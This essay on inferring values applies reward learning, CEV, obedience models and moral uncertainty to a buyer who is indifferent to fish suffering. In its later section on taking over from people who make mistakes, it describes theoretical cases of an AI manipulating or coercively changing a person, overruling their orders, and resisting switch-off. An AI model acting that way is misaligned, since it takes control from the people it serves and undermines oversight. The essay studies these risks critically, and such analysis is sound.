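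*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, discusses how to help someone with conflicting preferences, who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One could explain the conflict and do what they then ask. If their answer depends heavily on the explanation, the entry recommends something simpler, such as giving them what they would pick from all three. The fish buyer's answer might also depend on whether one says "a fish can hurt like a dog" or "you already ignore this in fish, so why not in dogs?", though both describe the same inconsistency.

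Tracing values back to their reasons can also expose a false belief. The buyer might give fish no weight because they think a fish forgets pain within seconds and that forgotten pain doesn't matter. Correcting the first belief could raise w, so even an assistant that counts only factual errors would have something to correct. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who values smoking only because they wrongly believe it hardly affects their health, but leaves open what an AI should do in such cases.

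### What would survive reflection

Philosophers have tried to define what people really want by imagining them better informed. In a 1979 book, Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want; de Font-Reaulx cites his 1986 article *Moral Realism* in connection with the smoker. The two tests can give different results, since a fully informed smoker might still crave cigarettes but want their uninformed self to quit.

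Under Brandt's test, a buyer who repeatedly watched fish suffocate and remained indifferent would not be making a mistake. The test sets conditions for reflection, but a person could meet them and still not care about fish. Repeated exposure might even make some people care less.

David Sobel, a critic of these theories, doubts that any single informed self could judge, because experiencing one kind of life can distort a person's sense of another. Someone who had worked on a trawler for twenty years and someone who had kept fish as pets would each know something about fish that the other didn't, and it isn't clear that one person could hold both points of view. A comment on the Arbital entry mentions another of Sobel's objections, that a perfected self might pity its ordinary self so much that it recommended death. The commenter proposes limiting the ideal self to knowledge and skills the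 person could gain with enough time.

The best-known version of this idea in AI is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposed that a superintelligent AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, wherever their wishes would then agree. Arbital compares this to bringing lemonade to a friend who asks for orange juice when there is only lemonade in the fridge. You expect that they would want the lemonade if they knew what was in the fridge.

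Arbital lists three ways to improve a person's judgment: more knowledge, more arguments, and better self-understanding. The indifferent buyer already has the relevant knowledge, but arguments or self-understanding might still change their mind. Arbital's example of self-understanding is someone who wants to ban green shoes for what they believe are good reasons, until they see how bitter they feel toward people who wear them. A fish buyer might similarly discover that they stopped caring about fish only because they like eating them.

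Two buyers who both have w = 0 today could differ after reflection, with one moving to 5 and the other staying at 0. Their purchases can't show which buyer would change, so the learner has to predict the effect of reflection, and there may be no single right prediction. *Animal welfare concerns are dominated by post-ASI futures* raises the possibility that extrapolation has no privileged endpoint. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes preferences as constructed, which casts doubt on the idea that each person already has a settled answer. If a buyer would settle on 5 after hearing a biologist first but on 0 after hearing a fisherman first, whoever chooses the order determines the result.

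An assistant that shows the buyer arguments may also be manipulating the buyer. Armstrong and Mindermann say that an AI overrides a person's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their behavior scores badly under that function. Suppose the buyer starts buying stunned fish after the assistant shows them a film. If w = 0 was a mistake, the film helped. If w = 0 was the buyer's true weight, the film left them 2 units worse off on each trip. The same behavior fits both accounts, so a learner needs a normative assumption to distinguish education from manipulation.

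Their definition has no neutral starting point, so failing to make someone fully rational also counts as an override. They reach the uncomfortable conclusion that a robot trying to serve an irrational person as well as possible would take control away from that person, and they acknowledge that their mathematics doesn't capture self-determination. This is a serious problem for the broadest view of error, because the more of a buyer's judgments an assistant may treat as mistakes, the more often it can overrule the buyer while claiming to act on the buyer's behalf.

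### Taking people as they are

One response is for the learner to accept people's indifference. *5. Moral value for sentient animals alas not yet* argues that people are free to grant animals moral worth or not, depending on the kind of society they want their descendants to live in. Moret (2023) reports in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* that Stuart Russell has suggested it would be hard to justify building a machine that cares more about animals than people do. Russell also thinks that people's preferences already include some concern for animals, and that a machine less short-sighted than people might act on that concern better than they do.

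This position protects the buyer from a paternalistic assistant and doesn't require anyone to predict the results of hypothetical reflection. But it also preserves people's current neglect. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence to pursue glorious deaths in battle. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (2025) similarly objects that aligning systems with observed human preferences before deployment can build people's biases into them.

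Peter Singer and Tse Yip Fai object to a proposal to build ethics into machines that assumes most people normally behave ethically. A reader's comment on *Peter Singer's first published piece on AI* (2022) quotes them as saying that most people buy factory-farmed products when they can afford them, so the assumption fails for animals. This objection depends on the view that factory farming is wrong. Someone who accepts the buyers' indifference as a value wouldn't agree, but would still have to explain why the Greeks' values were different.

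### Leaving it to extrapolation

Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would correct people's indifference only if they would correct it themselves. It extrapolates the wishes of living humans and no other animals. Arbital gives several reasons for leaving other animals out. If people would decide after reflection that mammals matter, the AI will act on that decision, whereas including mammals from the start would lock in a possible mistake. The extrapolated wishes of animals might also be very strange. And people who don't care about animals might think it unfair to give extra influence to those who do.

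Arbital expects animals to do reasonably well anyway, because strength of feeling counts as well as numbers. Suppose one rule has to cover everyone's fish, and one person in ten would pay 5 units to spare their own while the rest would pay nothing. Sparing a fish is then worth an average of 0.5 units per person, so if we simply add up the gains and costs, the minority's concern outweighs a surcharge of 0.4 but not one of 2. Arbital is optimistic because it expects that a superintelligence would leave people with little to gain from hurting animals. This is less reassuring while stunning still has a noticeable price.

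The method of combining wishes matters too. Arbital originally suggested a kind of parliament in which groups bargain. In one version, a randomly chosen member becomes dictator if bargaining fails. Thomas Cederborg objected that if 1% of people really wanted to create a hell for everyone else, and hell were 100 times as bad as heaven is good, that 1% could demand everything in return for not creating it. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agrees that this is reason enough not to start from a random dictator.

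### Counting the fish directly

Moret thinks human values are an unreliable route to animal welfare, so he proposes that a superintelligence extrapolate the wishes of all sentient beings, including any that come to exist later. He asks readers to imagine a version that extrapolates only the wishes of men, or only those of the head of the company that builds the AI. Women might do well if men turned out to be kind on reflection, but few people would accept that risk on their behalf. Moret thinks animals would face a greater risk if only human wishes counted, because people tend to care less about those who are less like them and already cause animals immense suffering for the taste of meat.

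People who write about AI ethics have mostly ignored animals too. *Including animals in ethics applied to AI* (Singer and Tse, 2023) found a discussion of animals in only one of 72 statements of AI principles, the Serbian government's, and in only seven of more than 200 papers and books.

Moret also points out that Yudkowsky would include young children and people who have never heard of AI, although they have no power over the project either. Arbital defends including them partly because ignoring powerless living people would make the designers "jerks". Moret argues that, if so, ignoring animals would too. This is a good reply to the argument from power, but it doesn't show what a trout would want after reflection, or that a wish reached that way would still be a trout's.

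It also doesn't settle how much each animal should count. A reader commenting on *Taking into account sentient non-humans in AI ambitious value learning* asks whether an ant would get an equal share. The answer would matter a great deal, since Rethink Priorities' projection for 2030 amounts to nearly 500 larvae killed on farms for every person alive.

Moret is unsure whether anyone should try his proposal. An AI that valued digital minds might create huge numbers of them and fail to notice that they were suffering. An accidental change of sign in the AI's objective would be especially bad if the system had correctly identified everything that can suffer. Opponents might also react so strongly that animals ended up worse off.

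Tse, Moret and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment*, argue for the more modest goal of giving AI a basic level of concern for animals, enough to prevent harm to them when doing so has no significant cost. An assistant with this concern would choose the stunned fish when both cost the same, even for a buyer with w = 0. Whether it would pay 2 units depends on what counts as significant. In a 2026 reply to critics, which PhilPeople summarizes, they say they limited their proposal to basic concern for pragmatic reasons, not because they think animals deserve no more.

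Companies could probably train some of this concern into their models. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that training on a small number of synthetic documents made language models more compassionate toward animals without harming their abilities or their conventional alignment. Compassion for animals and compassion for people seemed to reinforce each other.

If designers count the fish's suffering directly, they don't need to find out whether the buyer's indifference is a mistake. They assign a value a, in the same units as the price, to sparing a fish that suffering. For a buyer with w = 0, the advantage of the stunned fish becomes a − 2. This protects the fish from errors in the estimate of w, but the designers have to choose a, and the buyer pays for a concern that the buyer doesn't share.

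Ziesche would base such choices on evidence from the animals. In *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals*, he suggests giving AI systems raw data on animals' bodies and behavior, without the conclusions self-interested people have drawn from them, and using inverse reinforcement learning among other methods. He warns that a system told only to end suffering might painlessly kill every animal, and suggests giving weight to self-preservation to guard against this. But animals also make choices that harm them, such as eating unhealthy food or licking wounds, and Ziesche would let an AI override these by extrapolating what the animals would want in the long run. A learner that watched a trout instead of the shopper would therefore still need someone to decide which of the trout's choices were mistakes.

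## How should a system act when both readings fit?

An assistant that has only the sales records still has to put one fish or the other in the basket. Suppose it has narrowed the buyer down to two readings. Either the buyer is ignorant and has w = 5, or the buyer has little concern and w = 0.5. Let q be the probability that the buyer is ignorant, and let the assistant's own credence in fish pain be 0.9. By the buyer's own values, the expected benefit of stunning is

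0.9 × (0.5 + 4.5q)

This exceeds the surcharge of 2 once q passes about 0.38. (An inattentive buyer also has w = 5, so the assistant could count that reading in q too.)

Both buyers choose the stunned fish 18% of the time, so observing more purchases won't change q. The assistant's choice therefore depends on the prior, and a small change in the prior can reverse it. With the Gaussian prior from earlier, a standard deviation of 5 puts q at 0.379, and the assistant buys the standard fish. With a standard deviation of 6, q is 0.415 and it buys the stunned one. It would be hard to justify choosing 6 over 5 without relying on a view about which fish to buy.

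### Guarding against the worst case

An assistant that doesn't trust its q can ignore it and look at what each choice might lose.

| Choice | Loss if the buyer is ignorant | Loss if the buyer has little concern |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fish | 2.5 | 0 |
| Stunned fish | 0 | 1.55 |

Buying the stunned fish has the smaller maximum loss. If the assistant may choose at random, it does better by buying the stunned fish on 62% of trips, because its average loss is then 0.96 under either reading.

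*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) turns this reasoning into a general method. The method starts from the feasible set, which contains every reward function that fits the data. For each decision the system could make, it finds the reward function in the set under which that decision would turn out worst, then picks the decision whose worst case is least bad. Most existing methods take an arbitrary reward function from the set and use it as if it were the true one. The robust method also calculates how bad its worst case is, so designers can see whether they need more data before letting the system act.

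Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how strongly someone prefers one way of behaving to another. It finds the lowest and highest answers in the feasible set and reports the midpoint, which can't be wrong by more than half the range. In a small illustrative simulation, Alice drives along a road scattered with balls, squares and triangles, which she values at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The task was to estimate how much she would prefer always steering right to always steering left. The true answer was 0.39. After six pieces of feedback from Alice, anything between −0.62 and 1.02 was still possible, including that she preferred steering left. Rob-ReL answered 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82, while an arbitrary choice from the set could have been wrong by 1.64.

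For the fish buyer, the advantage of the stunned fish lies between −1.55 and 2.5. The midpoint is about 0.48, which favors the stunned fish. But the upper end assumes that w is at most 5, and the sales records don't set an upper limit on w. If the designers cap w at 3, the midpoint is −0.43, which favors the standard fish. The choice changes at a cap of about 3.9. The method doesn't need a prior on q, but the designers' cap on w now influences the choice as a prior would.

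Lazzati and Metelli (2025) discuss this problem in a later paper, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*. Without a cap, the worst-case loss is infinite whatever the system does, and nobody knows what bias a particular cap introduces. They also think worst-case planning can be too conservative, and propose averaging over the feasible set instead. They prove that giving equal probability to every reward function within fixed limits can make some behaviors more likely than others before any data arrive, so they construct priors that favor no behavior over any other.

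With these priors the average reward function has a very simple form. For a Boltzmann-rational person it is, up to a choice of units, the logarithm of how often the person takes each action. For the fish buyer, the stunned fish then scores

log 0.18 − log 0.82 ≈ −1.5

relative to the standard one, which is the D that the learner started with. In simulations where the researchers reversed the effect of every arrow key, the resulting policy still mostly replayed the keys that the expert had pressed. This may be sensible for a robot that has nothing else to go on. For the fish buyer, it means that a prior chosen for its neutrality about behavior ends up endorsing the neglect.

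### Waiting and asking

Finding out which reading is right would be most valuable at the threshold, q = 0.38, where it would save 0.96 units per trip. That is nearly half the surcharge, or about 48 units over 50 trips. Even at q = 0.05, it would save 6 units over the same period. For one shopper, then, a single well-chosen question of the kind Merker and colleagues' robot asks will usually help more than any refinement of the priors, unless the buyer would strongly prefer not to think about it.

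Someone designing a fish farm can't put the question to every customer before pouring the concrete, but they can keep their options open. Suppose q is 0.3. Installing stunners now loses an expected 0.34 units per fish, so a designer who maximizes expected reward leaves them out. Leaving room on the slaughter line for a stunner might cost 0.1 units per fish. If a survey later settles which reading is right, the expected gain is

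0.3 × 2.5 − 0.1 = 0.65

units for each fish killed after that. The fish that die before the survey get nothing. And if the designer only watches sales, the spare room is money wasted.

### Doing as the buyer says

The assistant could also follow orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step, uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person wants, and then takes the action that scores best on that estimate. The paper proves that if the robot's model of the person is right, the best robot of this kind does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better if the person makes mistakes. The paper calls the extra reward the autonomy advantage, and the robot can get it only by sometimes disobeying. In the paper's simulations, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed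 only the orders that were right.

In this model, the person knows the facts and errs only at random. A robot that applied the model to the ignorant fish buyer would infer that D is −1.5, conclude that the orders for stunned fish, 18% of the total, were random errors, and replace them with standard fish. At a credence of 0.9 in fish pain, each replacement leaves the buyer 2.5 units worse off, so blind obedience would have been better for them. Milli and colleagues warn that a wrong model can turn the autonomy advantage into "rebellion regret".

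They looked at one such error in detail. Robots that were missing some of the features people cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still did well, so it is safer to include too many features than too few. They also found a way for a robot to detect missing features. The robot obeys for a while (ten orders in their test) and checks how often an estimate based on a single order would recommend that same order. If the robot has the right features, the estimate should nearly always recommend it.

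This check wouldn't help at the fish counter. Either fish is the best choice under some weights on price and suffering, so the robot would pass every time, even though it is mistaken about what the buyer believes. The general advice of Milli and colleagues still applies: robots should err on the side of obedience until their models are better, and eventually decide for themselves when to obey.

That rule is reasonable for one shopper. The buyer still gets stunned fish when they ask for it, and they can change their mind. The rule gives much less guidance to a system that designs fisheries, because the owner gives the orders about slaughter lines, and a system that defers to the owner learns nothing about what the customers would want.

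### When improbable readings take over

If stunning costs 2 units per fish, the threshold for q is still 0.38 in a fishery with billions of fish, because the number of fish multiplies both the cost of stunning and the expected benefit from the small chance that people care. Large numbers matter when the total cost doesn't grow with the number of fish.

Insect farms could easily be like this. Suppose that a farm kills a billion larvae a year and could switch to a faster killing method for a flat 200 units. Its designer thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that larvae feel pain, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that customers, if certain that larvae suffer, would give each larva a weight of 0.01 rather than zero. The expected benefit is a millionth of a unit per larva, which is too small for a shopper buying a bag of feed to sensibly act on. For the whole farm it is 1,000 units a year, so the farm should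 switch, even though there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the larvae suffer and the customers would mind.

| Policy | One fish shopper, q = 0.3 | The insect farm |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize expected reward | Standard fish | Switch |
| Limit the worst loss | Stunned fish on 62% of trips | Switch, even if it cost hundreds of thousands of units |
| Keep options open | Put off buying until the buyer replies | Build so that the farm can switch later |
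| Ask | Worth up to 0.75 units per trip | Worth up to 200 units a year |
| Defer | Whichever fish the buyer orders | Whatever the owner orders |

An improbable reading can also determine the choice when only one fish is at stake. A buyer with w = 5,000 and a credence of 0.0001 has the same w·b as the others and buys the same fish. If the assistant gives that reading one chance in 1,000, the reading adds 4.5 units to the expected benefit of stunning, more than twice the surcharge. The assistant would then buy the stunned fish because of a reading it is 99.9% sure is false.

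In an essay for Rethink Priorities, Hayley Clatterbuck works through the same problem for charities, where the uncertainty is whether the animals are sentient. In her example, one program helps 100 million shrimp a little and another helps 1,000 people a lot. If there is a 10% chance that shrimp are sentient, the expected gain is 100,000 units for the shrimp and 40,000 for the people. The philosopher Jeff Sebo uses the term "rebugnant conclusion" for the general result that we should often put vast numbers of tiny animals first.

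Clatterbuck replies that a reasonable person can be averse to risk, but whom they favor depends on the kind of risk aversion. Someone who most wants to avoid terrible outcomes will favor the shrimp even more strongly, because the terrible outcome is that shrimp are sentient and nobody helped them. Someone who most wants to avoid achieving nothing will favor the people. Someone who distrusts shaky probabilities will either favor the people too or fund research into whether shrimp are sentient.

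Her formula for the first two attitudes starts from the worst result and squares the probability of each improvement over that result. The formula moves the fish buyer's threshold a long way in both directions.

| Attitude to risk | Buys the stunned fish when q is above |
|---|---|
| Averse to terrible outcomes | 0.20 |
| Neutral | 0.38 |
| Averse to making no difference, or making things worse | 0.66 |

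Hilary Greaves and colleagues object that the last attitude is about the person acting, who wants to be the cause of something good. The assistant's reluctance to waste 2 units does nothing for a fish that suffocates. It is also unclear whose attitude to risk the assistant should adopt, since the buyer's purchases don't reveal that either.

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* defends another reply, which is to ignore very small probabilities. This would stop the farm from switching if the cutoff were one in 1,000 or higher. But we can make any reading improbable by describing it more finely. "The buyer's w is between 4 and 6" might have a probability of 0.3, but if we cut that range into a thousand slices, each slice falls below the cutoff.

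Philosophers have found that every way out has a drawback like this. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett, 2024) calls a decision theory fanatical if it would give up any sure gain for a tiny chance of a large enough one, and argues for a more moderate view. But *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas) proves that a theory that isn't fanatical must either pass up arbitrarily large possible gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or sometimes rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

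A different approach limits how much each reading can influence the decision. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, train agents that are unsure which ethical theory is right. If the agent simply averages the theories' scores, a theory that uses bigger numbers dominates the decision. In one of their alternatives, variance voting, the agent rescales the scores so that each theory's preferences vary by the same amount, then weights them by its credence in each theory. With two fish to choose from, this becomes a majority vote weighted by probability, and the assistant buys the stunned one when q is above 0.5. A reading with w = 5,000 and a probability of one in 1,000 gets only one-thousandth of the vote.

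In another, Nash voting, each theory gets a budget of votes to spend over time. This method can ignore how much is at stake for each theory, and it can miss a compromise that is no theory's first choice. Ecoffet and Lehman intend both methods for theories with no common scale, and recommend simple averaging where there is one. The fish readings have a common scale, because w is in units of money, so voting discards information about how much the fish buyer may lose.

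For one shopper, the common scale suggests a simpler answer, which is to cap w. Since w is what the buyer would pay, it can't exceed what the buyer has, and few people would spend a year's wages on one trout. A sensible cap therefore rules out the reading with w = 5,000. It doesn't help with the larvae, where each weight is already tiny and the total is large only because there are so many of them.

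For the larvae, I would first check where the one chance in 1,000 came from. If customers never think about larvae, their purchases fit a weight of −0.01 as well as 0.01, and if the two readings are equally probable, the expected benefit is zero. The case for switching depends on the assumption that people are more likely to mind suffering than to enjoy it. That is surely true, but with a billion larvae, what the farm does depends on whether the chance is one in 1,000 or one in 10,000, and nobody can estimate it that precisely.

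### Taking over from people who make mistakes

The more confident a system is that neglect is a mistake, the less reason it has to accept a refusal. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) analyze this problem for a robot that a person may want to switch off. According to Milli and colleagues' summary, whether the robot obeys depends on how unsure it is of what the person wants and how rational the person is.

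In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe an extreme case. An AI can either leave a person alone or change them so that they perfectly pursue a goal the AI chooses, by methods ranging from manipulative advertising to coercive brain surgery. They then compare two reward functions. The ordinary one stays the same whatever the AI does. The "twisted" one matches it unless the AI changes the person, in which case the new goal counts as what the person really wants. Nothing the person did before the change can be evidence against the twisted function, so only the prior makes it unlikely.

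Let its probability be ε. The expected value of changing the person is

ε × (value by the twisted reward function) + (1 − ε) × (value by the ordinary one)

Suppose leaving someone alone is worth 10 units. The AI could instead turn them into a contented collector of bottle caps, which is worth 9 by the ordinary reward function and 5,000 by the twisted one. With ε at one in 1,000, the change has an expected value of about 14, so the AI makes it. Because the AI picks the person's new goal, it will look for one that is very easy to satisfy and does little harm to their ordinary interests. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager. As before, an improbable reading dominates the decision, but now the AI can bring that reading about.

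An AI can gain by taking control from a person who makes mistakes, even without the twisted reward function. An assistant that is sure the fish buyer is ignorant calculates that they lose 2.5 units on 82% of trips, so taking over the shopping would gain about 2 units a trip. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the darker side of the argument against blind obedience.

We could count the buyer's wish to do their own shopping as a loss of k units whenever the assistant overrules them. The expected gain from buying the stunned fish against orders is then

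4.05q − 1.55 − k

With k = 1, the assistant should overrule the buyer only if q is at least 0.63. With k = 2.5 or more, it should never overrule them, however sure it is that they are ignorant, though it can still tell them what it knows about fish. But k can't be inferred from the sales records either, and an AI that is free to estimate it may favor a low value because that makes overruling the buyer easier to justify.

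### What each mistake costs

If the assistant takes an ignorant buyer to be indifferent, the buyer loses 2.5 units by their own values, and a fish that probably feels pain dies without stunning. If it takes a nearly indifferent buyer to be ignorant, the buyer loses 1.55 units and a say in their own shopping, but the fish is spared that death. Counting only the buyer's losses, the first mistake is somewhat worse, so the threshold is below one half.

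Counting the fish directly widens the gap. If the designers add a value of 1 for sparing a fish that suffers, the threshold falls from 0.38 to 0.16. If they add more than about 1.7, the assistant should buy the stunned fish even for a buyer it knows to have little concern. That may well be the right policy, but the designers shouldn't present it as a finding about what the buyer wants.

Some of these mistakes are also easier to correct than others. A company can refund a surcharge, though it can't undo the experience of being overruled, and it can do nothing for a dead fish. But when a fishery adds the surcharge to all its fish, everyone who eats them pays it, including people who can barely afford it and were never asked. A single system that makes this choice for a whole industry would also repeat its mistakes everywhere, whereas a thousand assistants with different priors would make different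 mistakes.

Buyers who pay too much for fish will notice and complain. Buyers whom the system wrongly took to be indifferent won't complain, because they don't know that the fish suffered, and the fish can't complain either. A company that adjusts its system in response to complaints will therefore hear about only one of the two mistakes, and will drift toward reading neglect as indifference whichever reading is true.
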